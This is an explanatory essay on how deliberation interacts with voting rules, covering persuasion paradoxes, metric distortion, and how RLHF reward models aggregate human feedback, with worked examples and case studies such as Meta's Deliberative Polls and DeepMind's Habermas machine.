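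The model also assumes that everyone is sincere and that each of the six possible rankings has at least one supporter at the start, so somebody already holds the correct one. A group that starts out unanimously wrong has nobody to correct it. For this reason, Perote-Peña and Piggins suggest that unanimity deserves more respect when it results from persuasion.

Even if members always resolve their disagreements correctly, they may have to reconsider something that nobody disputed. Suppose everyone in a group wrongly thinks that C is better than A, but the discussion convinces them that A is better than B and B is better than C. Perote-Peña and Piggins assume that they then give up their shared mistake to stay consistent. This violates independence, the condition that List thought it most plausible to drop.

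With four options, Perote-Peña and Piggins find a truth-revealing procedure if people can still talk when they disagree on three of the six pairs of options. If people can talk only when they disagree on at most one pair, the procedure they offer requires a designer who already knows which option is best, so there is little need for a panel.

Perote-Peña and Piggins chose assumptions that favour defenders of deliberation, and their model is most convincing as a warning to those defenders. If a group can elect the worst option even when the truth wins every debate, it can't expect good discussion to make up for a badly chosen voting rule.

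### When better judges make a worse group

The best voting rule in this model depends on the discussion before it, since antiplurality is the only scoring rule that works when persuasion is difficult and the only one that fails when persuasion is easier. *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* (Siebe 2024) argues that whether one way of organising a discussion is better than another, or than no discussion at all, in turn depends on how the group will combine its members' judgements afterwards.

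Siebe supports this with two models of a "tragic rise in competence", in which discussion makes individual members more reliable but the group less so. A simple example, not one of Siebe's models, shows how this can happen. Eleven people face a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. Discussion then leads them all to the same conclusion, which is right 70% of the time.

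| | A randomly chosen member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Without discussion | 60% | 75% |
| After discussion | 70% | 70% |

Every member has improved, but they now all make the same mistakes, so a majority vote no longer corrects individual errors. The group should therefore hold the discussion if it will pick one member at random to decide, but skip the discussion if it will take a majority vote.

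The outcome also depends on who talks to whom. In *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023) simulated 100 voters, 80 from a majority and 20 from a minority. The voters elected five of fifty candidates by listing those they approved of. During discussion, listeners moved part of the way towards a speaker's rating of a candidate if it was not too far from their own. Discussion generally increased both the voters' total satisfaction and the number who approved of at least one winner. It helped more when voters heard more diverse opinions.

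When discussion was well organised, electing the five candidates with the most approvals did as well as more complex rules designed to represent groups in proportion to their size. This is useful for a citizens' assembly that wants a method it can explain. But listeners in this model can only move closer to speakers, so discussion tends to remove the disagreements that the complex rules are meant to handle. The finding may not hold when a minority listens and remains unconvinced.

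### Will members say what they know?

All the members in these models are honest, but Odora proved that no voting rule can make honesty in every voter's interest once the electorate is large enough. The proof concerns two-candidate elections in which voters have *partially conflicting interests*. Everyone would want a candidate who was much more capable than the other, but voters divide by ideology if the two are about equally capable. Nobody knows which situation they are in, but each voter has some evidence to share before the vote.

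Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, sets out the underlying model without the discussion stage. Candidate B's relative merit is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each voter receives a signal that favours B with probability θ and A otherwise. On average, half of voters lean towards each candidate, but nobody knows how anyone else leans. Electing B instead of A is worth θ − π to voters who lean towards B and θ − (1 − π) to those who lean towards A, where π is a fixed number below 1/2.

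If π is 0.35, everyone prefers A when θ is below 0.35 and B when it is above 0.65. In between, each voter prefers the option they lean towards. If about a thousand voters report their signals honestly and then vote by majority, one report moves the shared estimate of θ by only about 0.001, so it can change votes only if the estimate is almost exactly 0.35 or 0.65.

- *If the estimate is about 0.35*, voters who lean towards B are undecided. If they vote for A, A is certain to win, and if they vote for B, the election is roughly even. This voter values A over B by 0.3, so hiding the signal and tipping them towards A is worth about 0.15.
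- *If the estimate is about 0.65*, voters who lean towards A are undecided, including this one. Hiding the signal might help elect the wrong candidate, but by this voter's own standards the loss is less than 0.001.

The second situation is about twice as likely as the first, but the possible loss is so small that the voter should claim to have a signal favouring A.

In a group of three, one report moves the estimate by 0.2, so hiding a signal could elect A when even this voter would clearly prefer B. With the same value of π, the expected gain from lying is about 0.010 and the expected loss is about 0.019, so the voter does better by being honest. This fits the working-paper version, in which Odora notes that truthful communication may be an equilibrium in small electorates and finds that majority rule promotes it most.

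Large electorates can also choose badly without discussion. In Odora's model, if the chance that ideology divides the voters is at least one in three, voters in a large electorate ignore their evidence and vote by ideology. (Odora considers only equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy.) If ideological leanings are evenly split, the election is then close to a coin toss, even when one candidate is better for everybody. Discussion would be valuable here, but voters have a reason to mislead one another. Odora leaves open whether a large electorate could still find the right candidate by talking first.

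The theorem rules out complete honesty but still allows some useful discussion. People may also lie less than the theory predicts. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2020) reports an experiment in which committee members knew one another's conflicting preferences and could send messages before voting. Participants lied little overall. Most of the naive ones consistently told the truth, while the sophisticated ones consistently lied. An organiser might therefore worry less about the average participant than about a few skilled liars whom the rest believe.

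### The option with the lowest total cost

When there is no correct answer, a group can still ask which option is best for its members taken together. Rankings usually make this hard to answer because they don't record how much people care. For example, a hundred residents of a road one kilometre long have to choose between two sites for a library, X at the western end and Y at the eastern end. Fifty live just west of the midpoint and fifty live at the eastern end. Everyone prefers the nearer site, so the vote is tied.

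| | Fifty near the midpoint | Fifty at the eastern end | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library at X | 25 km | 50 km | 75 km |
| Library at Y | 25 km | 0 km | 25 km |

A rule that breaks the tie in favour of X makes residents travel three times as far as necessary. Breaking it in favour of Y can be just as bad, because the votes would be the same if fifty people lived at the western end and fifty just east of the midpoint.

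*Metric distortion* generalises this example. Members and options are points in a space, and the distance between a member and an option measures how bad the option is for that member. The distances can represent differences of opinion as well as travel, as long as they obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going between two points via a third is never shorter than going directly. The rule uses only the members' rankings, not the distances. Its distortion is the highest possible ratio of the chosen option's total distance from the members to the lowest such total for any option, over all rankings and all distances that fit them.

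The library example shows that no deterministic rule, meaning one that doesn't involve chance, can guarantee a distortion below 3. Some deterministic rules achieve exactly 3 for any number of options, but they need members' full rankings. *Tournament rules* use only how many members prefer each option to each of the others. They are convenient when there are many options, because each person can compare just a few. But because they use less information, no deterministic tournament rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.11, and the best guarantee proved so far is about 3.93.

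### Matching people who disagree

Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *Deliberation via Matching*, show that conversations between two people can make up for the missing information. Their protocol has four steps:

1. For each pair of options, match as many people as possible with someone who has the opposite preference.
2. Each couple discusses the two options and backs the one with the lower combined cost to them.
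3. An option's score against its rival is the number of people who prefer it plus *w* times the number of couples who back it. Dividing by the two options' combined score turns this into a share.
4. Choose an option that does well enough against every rival, either directly or through a third option. Its share against the rival must be at least 1 − λ, or there must be a third option against which its share is at least 1 − λ and whose own share against the rival is at least λ.

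On the road, each couple consists of one person from near the midpoint and one from the eastern end. Their combined distance is 1.5 km to X and 0.5 km to Y, so all fifty couples back Y. If a couple counts as much as one person's vote, Y wins by 100 to 50.

With two options and *w* = 1, the protocol's distortion is at most 2. Suppose A wins among *n* people, of whom *a* prefer A and *b* prefer B. Suppose also that *k* couples back A and the options are a distance *d* apart.

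1. A supporter of B is at most *d* further from A than from B. Supporters of A are no further from A than from B, and neither, taken together, are couples who back A. So A's total cost exceeds B's by at most (*b* − *k*)*d*.
2. A supporter of A is at least *d*/2 from B, and a couple who back A are together at least *d* from B. So B's total cost is at least (*a* + *k*)*d*/2.
3. The ratio of A's cost to B's is therefore at most 1 + 2(*b* − *k*)/(*a* + *k*), which equals 2*n*/(*a* + *k*) − 1.
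4. A can win only if *a* + *k* is at least two thirds of *n*, so the ratio is at most 2.

No other deterministic rule based on votes and conversations between two people can guarantee less than 2. Suppose two of three residents prefer X, the third prefers Y, and both possible pairs back Y. These results fit two different arrangements on the road.

| Where the two supporters of X live | Where the supporter of Y lives | Total distance to X | Total distance to Y |
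|---|---|---|---|
| At X | At Y | 1 km | 2 km |
| At the midpoint | At Y | 2 km | 1 km |

In the first arrangement, the couples are evenly balanced and happen to settle on Y. Whichever site the rule chooses, the total distance may be twice the minimum. Tossing a coin reduces the expected total to 1.5 times the minimum.

With three or more options, setting *w* to 1 and λ to 1/2 allows a distortion of 4. Munagala and colleagues prove that better values reduce it to 3, the lowest that any choice of *w* and λ can achieve. So a tournament rule with conversations matches the best deterministic rules based on full rankings. In earlier work by Goel, Goyal and Munagala, a protocol in which every group of three deliberates achieved a distortion below 3, but the version with groups of two achieved only 4.414.

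The protocol can use random samples of voters instead of having everyone discuss every pair of options. In a Duke University master's thesis, *The Power of Two*, Ye (2026) proves that such samples are enough to bring the distortion as close to 3 as desired, with high probability. The sample needed for each pair of options doesn't grow with the population, so in a large enough electorate hardly anyone would have more than one conversation. Ye also considers rules that use the joint preferences of every possible couple on every pair of options. Even these cannot guarantee a distortion below 2, and nobody knows whether a deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee one below 3.

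In this model, discussion only reveals how much people care, and nobody changes their mind. Ye calls the conversation an "aggregation primitive" and says that it does not represent persuasion. By contrast, people give up mistakes in Perote-Peña and Piggins's model and exchange evidence in Odora's. Munagala and colleagues defend leaving out changes of mind by pointing out that when a small sample deliberates for a large population, changes within the sample barely affect the population's preferences. This is reasonable for a national consultation but not for a committee in which everybody takes part.

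The model also assumes that couples correctly identify the option with the lower combined cost. They can do this in the road example because anyone can check where people live. But in a conversation about values, someone could exaggerate a mild preference, and the guarantee of 3 doesn't cover that case.

### Who bears the cost, and who gains from persuading

A low total distance can be unfairly distributed. If ninety residents live at X and ten live at Y, building the library at X gives the lowest possible total, 10 km, but the ten residents at Y travel all of it. If the town chooses sites for a school, a clinic and a swimming pool in the same way, it will build them all at X, and the same ten people will lose all four decisions even though each one minimises the total distance.

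When distances represent opinions, conformity also counts as an improvement by this standard. If the ninety persuade the ten to agree with them, the total distance falls to zero, whether or not their arguments were good.

A rule with low distortion can still leave persuaders worse off. The Copeland rule, which chooses the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes, has a distortion of at most 5. It treats all members alike and never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. So by Adachi and colleagues' theorem, it must sometimes leave every successful persuader worse off.

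A rule that protects persuaders can also have very high distortion. For example, one rule that satisfies NNRD keeps a default unless everyone ranks the same option first. Suppose 99 of 100 members are exactly at another option, and the last member is halfway between the two and ranks the default first. The group keeps the default, even though its total distance from the members is 199 times that of the other option.

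Munagala and colleagues' protocol uses more than rankings, so the theorem doesn't show whether persuasion can backfire under it. The bound of 3 doesn't show this either, because distortion compares the options while everyone's opinions stay fixed, whereas NNRD compares the results before and after somebody changes their mind.

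## What happens when human feedback is pooled into a reward model?

AI developers also combine people's judgements when they train a chat assistant by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A company shows raters pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. It fits a reward model to their answers, then trains the assistant to produce responses that the model scores highly. Raters normally work alone, but if they talked and some changed their minds, the fitted scores would change too.

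### From comparisons to scores

The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which each response *x* has a score *r(x)* and the chance that a rater prefers *x* to *y* is

e^*r(x)* / (e^*r(x)* + e^*r(y)*)

Only the difference between the scores matters. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The scores come from the comparisons in four steps:

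1. A rater compares two responses. The company records the prompt, the response the rater preferred and the other response.
2. The company pools the records of all raters into one dataset.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise its total loss. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.
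4. The company trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step discards raters' identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a rater's identity *hidden context* because it affects the answers but the reward model never receives it. If six of eight raters firmly prefer B to A, the data look the same as if all eight were unsure and each had a 75% chance of picking B. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model describes the second situation, where disagreement is noise around a shared opinion.

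Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, provided that raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. The argument is short:

1. Slightly raising a response's score changes the total loss at a rate equal to the number of wins the model predicts for it minus the number it actually had. At the minimum, these two numbers are equal for every response.
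2. Suppose *x* has a higher score than *y*. The model then predicts that *x* beats any third response more often than *y* does, and that *x* beats *y* more than half the time. So it predicts more wins in total for *x*.
3. Since predicted wins equal actual wins, *x* also had more actual wins.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 1 back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on paired comparisons in the 1920s.

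The Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions and could mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the raters come from richer families and lose 0.05 each because they find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 1 each. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.16, but raters prefer it to leaving the grant out in only a fifth of comparisons. The Borda count also tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this is one reason some assistants feel like "the safe average".

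### Do the classical theorems apply?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) was among the first papers to apply impossibility theorems to RLHF. Mishra argues from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can align an AI system while respecting democratic norms, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. The link to the Borda count shows which of Arrow's conditions a freely fitted reward model violates, namely independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is a real drawback, but many democratic voting rules share it.

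Mishra also concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The conclusion relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that giving at least two people the final say over private matters can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Mishra's example doesn't produce the conflict. In it, two raters rank three ways an assistant could describe a political party. The first rater prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". The second prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". If the first decides between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated", the answer "not fascist" respects both decisions and overrides no unanimous preference. Sen's theorem guarantees that some other rankings would produce the conflict, but it assumes one outcome for everybody, whereas an assistant can answer different users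 differently. Mishra's own recommendation is to build systems for particular groups, which takes advantage of this.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) develop this criticism into a research programme on whose feedback developers should collect, in what form, and how they should combine it. In one of their proposals, several raters rank the same responses, the developer combines the rankings by an explicit rule, and the reward model is trained on the combined ranking. The developer would then have to choose a rule rather than use something like the Borda count by default.

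### Eight raters who talk

Suppose eight raters compare every pair of the responses A, B and C. The only rater who ranks them A, B, C then persuades the two who rank them B, A, C to switch to his ranking. All eight repeat their comparisons.

| Ranking | Raters before discussion | Raters after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 |
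| B, C, A | 1 | 1 |

The next table shows how many comparisons each response wins and the scores that minimise the loss. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the loss, so A's score is set to 0.

| Response | Wins before | Score before | Wins after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.88 | 8 | 0.17 |
| C | 9 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.34 |

The reward model now gives its highest score to C, the persuader's last choice, even though C won no more comparisons than before. The two converts moved two wins from B to A, which dropped B below C but did not lift A above C. This example is derived from the Borda result rather than taken from a reported experiment.

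As in the first version of the instant-runoff example, the converts also moved toward the rater who ranks the responses C, A, B. If that rater counts as a persuader, the example does not violate NNRD. The earlier Borda example with seven members avoids this complication because, if those members were raters, the only persuader would lose.

In ordinary RLHF, one paid rater among thousands could hardly foresee such an effect, so there is little reason to worry that raters will withhold their arguments.

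### From scores to behaviour

An assistant can respond at random, so it need not always give the response that the reward model scores highest. If training at the fourth step works perfectly, the assistant's chance of giving a response is its original chance multiplied by e^(*s* × score), rescaled so that the chances add up to 1. The number *s* measures how strongly the company optimises for the scores. Halpern and colleagues warn that a large *s* can turn a small gap between scores into a large difference in behaviour.

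If the assistant originally gave A, B and C equally often, the eight raters' discussion would have these effects:

| How the assistant uses the scores | Chances of A, B and C before | Chances of A, B and C after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation (*s* = 1) | 18%, 44%, 37% | 28%, 33%, 39% |
| Strong optimisation (*s* = 10) | 0%, 85%, 15% | 3%, 15%, 82% |
| Always gives the top response | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

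Suppose the persuader values A at 1 and C at 0. Under weak optimisation, winning over the two converts helps the persuader if they value B below about 0.84. Under strong optimisation, it helps only if they value B below about 0.04. So how badly persuasion backfires depends on a training setting that the raters never see.

A theorem in Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, helps to explain this. They start from the assistant's effects on people instead of its scores. Each response has numerical features, and a person's satisfaction with the response is a weighted sum of them. For each choice between two responses, they multiply the difference in features by how much more than half the time the assistant picks the first. They then average the results over all such choices to get a list of numbers called the assistant's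 *impact*. Each person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, weighted by that person's own weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an assistant trained in the standard way has the same impact as one that settles each choice by picking a rater at random and following that rater's judgement. This holds if the assistant faces the same choices in use as in training, and picks between responses with exactly the probabilities the fitted model predicts. If raters also answer without noise and the same pool covers every choice, the result is a random dictatorship and no rater gains by lying.

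This result is compatible with the eight-rater example because the two differ in optimisation. If an assistant were given a random pair from A, B and C and chose between them using the fitted probabilities, it would give each response in proportion to its wins. A's chance would rise from 5/24 to 7/24, B's would fall from 10/24 to 8/24, and C's would stay at 9/24, so the persuader would gain. The harm appears only when the company optimises the assistant for the highest score, which is normally the purpose of a reward model.

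Describing an assistant by its impact also makes it easier to protect individuals, because welfare is linear in the impact. A developer can therefore maximise total welfare subject to a floor for every individual. This amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Maximising total welfare, standard RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of them worse off than an assistant that chose at random. A floor removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people. These results assume that a weighted sum of features captures what people want.

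### Scoring responses that nobody has rated

A classical voting rule ranks only the options on the ballot. A reward model has to score new responses as well, and does so by learning from their features, which limits the combinations of scores it can give. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call *linear social choice*. Each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of features, and so must the reward model's. They test two axioms:

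- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can produce, the scores produce that ranking.

The ordinary Borda count satisfies the first but not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that in the linear setting the standard fit violates both, and so does a fit with any other convex loss of the usual kind.

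This example adapts their proof. Two raters judge a response by its detail plus twice the quality of its sources. A third cares only about brevity. All three compare every pair of the responses W, X, Y and Z. The features are measured relative to Y.

| Response | Detail | Sources | Value to first two raters | Value to third rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
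| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, but the reward model scores Y higher. The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.33 and sources a weight of 0.21, so Z loses more for its missing detail than it gains for its better sources. Each pair in the ranking W, X, Z, Y also has majority support, and a weighted sum can produce that ranking, so the fit violates both axioms.

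Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When raters disagree about a comparison, a large gap in scores raises the loss whichever response scores higher, so disagreement in effect limits how large the weights can be. Comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on how the fit sets the weights within that limit. Here, the three raters split two to one on five of the six comparisons. They agree only on Y against Z, but the features of Y and Z are so similar that this unanimous judgement has little effect on the fit.

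The gap of 0.001 would make almost no difference to an assistant. Ge and colleagues also use near-identical responses to produce the reversal, so the theorem shows that reversals can happen, not that they are large or common. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when a developer trains a model to follow a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and treats each principle as a voter. A response that is better on every principle should then get a higher score.

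A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail if the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or come from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. But their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

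Changing the data works better. A linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality even for pairs that nobody has compared if the comparisons cover every direction of difference in the features equally and all the differences have the same length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering every direction may require new data. Hollender and Kraiczy say in their conference abstract that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees", but they show in the full version of November 2026 that pairwise majority consistency still fails. They doubt that this is a serious loss. If two groups of raters want different weights, the axiom requires the model to switch completely from one group's weights to the other's once the balance passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

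Ge and colleagues instead propose a new rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which fills the ranking from the top down. The candidates for each place are the responses that a weighted sum of features could put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and the rule picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. In the example it returns W, X, Z, Y. The rule satisfies both axioms, always puts a majority's first choice at the top, and never demotes the top response because a rater has moved it up.

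But like the ordinary Copeland rule, it must sometimes leave every successful persuader worse off if the features are rich enough to allow every ranking.

### Unlimited responses and a sample of raters

Language models can generate any number of responses, many of them near-copies of one another, and these copies can change the Borda ranking. Suppose three of five raters prefer X to Y, so X wins three comparisons and Y wins two. The developer then adds a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. Y beats the paraphrase five times and X beats it three times, so Y now has seven wins in total and X has six. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, though nobody has changed their mind. Hollender and Kraiczy report that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have found a way to reweight the comparisons that prevents this.

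*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the scores also depend on which pairs the raters see. If the eight raters never compared A with B, the scores of B and C would be equal both before and after the discussion, so the reward model would not reflect the persuader's success.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. The change would not help the persuader among the eight raters. If a tied contest counts as half a win, B and C share first place before the discussion and C leads alone after it. Ge and colleagues prove that, in linear social choice, every rule based only on the majority's preference on each pair violates Pareto optimality.

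The raters also do not include everyone the assistant will affect. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. An aggregation rule that treats all raters alike can still treat users very unequally if the raters are unrepresentative. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way organisers choose members of citizens' assemblies. They also suggest training a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response, then combining the predictions for a representative population.

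Another approach, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, keeps some information about disagreement without identifying the raters. They train reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. They tested these models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant. With one version of the new method, judging each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Using the low end counts heavily against any response that some raters would score low, which suits safety but could also let a small minority block useful answers.

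### Lotteries instead of scores

Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response people value most on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to their own Bradley-Terry-Luce model, where *β* measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. A method's distortion is the highest possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case.

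If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2. With *β* = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but the bound is still about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the possible value. The Borda count's distortion is at least about *β*, roughly twice the minimum. When the assistant must also stay close to its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, or have no limit if the company samples the two responses in a pair together instead of independently.

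*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum of about *β*/2 in all these settings. Instead of fitting scores, it treats training as a game in which two players each try to produce the response that raters prefer, and it trains the assistant to play an equilibrium strategy, which may be random. If the assistant doesn't have to stay close to its original behaviour, the result is a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities over responses that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this rule for language models, partly because it always chooses a response that beats every other by a majority, if there is one, and is unaffected by near-copies of responses.

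Maximal lotteries do not protect persuaders, though, as the adjusted group of seventeen from the discussion of instant-runoff voting shows.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Members ranking A, B, C | 6 | 8 |
| Members ranking C, A, B | 5 | 5 |
| Members ranking B, C, A | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of A | 41% | 41% |
| Chance of B | 29% | 6% |
| Chance of C | 29% | 53% |

Only A's six supporters persuade anyone, and they convert two voters. This makes A no more likely to win, and it moves nearly a quarter of the probability from the supporters' second choice to their last. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. The conversions increase A's margin over B from 5 votes to 9, which makes C more likely to win.

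## What do AI projects do when the people giving feedback deliberate?

Some AI companies and laboratories have asked the public to discuss how AI systems should behave, or have built systems to help people find common ground. A few measured how much participants' views changed. Some projects then combine the new views using a voting rule, while others leave the decision to the company.

### How far discussion changes views about chatbots

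In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online Deliberative Poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend, participants considered 38 proposals in small video groups, with arguments for and against each, and asked experts questions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports participants' answers before and after deliberation. One question was how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot.

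| Preferred answer | US before | US after | Spain before | Spain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every response | 34% | 19% | 22% | 6% |
| Periodically | 27% | 37% | 29% | 43% |
| Only when the user registers | 30% | 39% | 39% | 45% |
| Never | 6% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Don't know | 3% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

In the United States, a plurality vote would have chosen constant reminders before the discussion and a single notice afterwards. The median answer was "periodically" both times, so a group using the median rule would have made the same decision. This comparison assumes that people's rankings are single-peaked from constant reminders to none, which can't be checked from the poll because each participant picked only one answer.

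Participants' opposition to letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user also rose, by between 11 and 16 percentage points in every country. Other views hardly changed. In Germany, 58.6% of participants initially favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity with their permission, and 58.4% did so afterwards.

Some of the movement came from people who started without an opinion. Before the weekend, 19% of Germans didn't know whether chatbots made for amusement should prefer edgy answers to inoffensive ones, and afterwards only 5% didn't know. The impossibility theorems don't describe this kind of change, since they assume that everyone starts with a complete ranking or judgement set.

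People may also answer a survey differently the second time for reasons unrelated to discussion, so the organisers surveyed a control group of 1,108 people twice without inviting them to the event. The figures above are raw changes among participants, and they overstate the event's effect if the control group's answers changed in the same direction. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points, and trying one, rather than hearing arguments, may have changed some minds. Only 39% of the people invited took part, which makes the results harder to generalise.

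Later polls were about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Meta and Stanford held one in October 2024 with nearly 900 people in five countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another, held in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India, in which Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. In discussion they were open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. So asking people only whether they want agents to handle money could miss the conditions under which they would accept it.

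### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind's *Habermas machine* uses AI to mediate between people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending around fifteen minutes on each.

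1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, which goes to the machine and not to the other members.
2. A language model drafts sixteen possible group statements.
3. A reward model, fitted to earlier participants' rankings, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
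5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those.
7. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one person in each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Because the mediators were motivated amateurs, the result doesn't show whether the machine would beat professional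 mediators.

Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised winner to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so another experiment compared revisions made with and without the criticisms. Members ranked the revisions made with the criticisms higher than those made without them.

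Tessler and colleagues measured changes of opinion by asking members before and after the session whether they agreed with a position on each issue. A group's *agreement* is the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average change in agreement, three sets of groups | +9, +9 and +6 points |
| Groups with everyone on one side, first set | 23% before, 39% after |
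| Change when members only read and rated one another's opinions | −0.5 points, not significant |
| Rounds in which a member reported moving closer to the group | 30% |
| Rounds in which a member reported no change | 60% |

The third row matters most because it shows that neither answering the survey twice nor reading other people's opinions was enough to make a group's views converge. But the effect may not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won.

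The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence of a common shift on five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

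### Does the machine respond well to changed minds?

The Schulze method chooses the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. If three options form a cycle, it ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. Very similar statements don't split the vote, so the method avoids the problem that near-copies cause for the Borda count. It also treats members alike and never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. By Adachi and colleagues' theorem, it must therefore violate NNRD. This example with three statements and nine members shows how.

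| Ranking | Members before | Members after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 |
| Schulze winner | B | C |

At first B beats each of the others by five votes to four. The member in the first row then persuades two members in the second row to adopt the ranking A, B, C. Now A beats B by six to three, C beats A by six to three, and B beats C by only five to four. The method disregards that last majority, so C wins. The only persuader has moved the outcome from their second choice to their last. (The theorem covers groups of five as well, but a group of nine lets the example avoid ties.)

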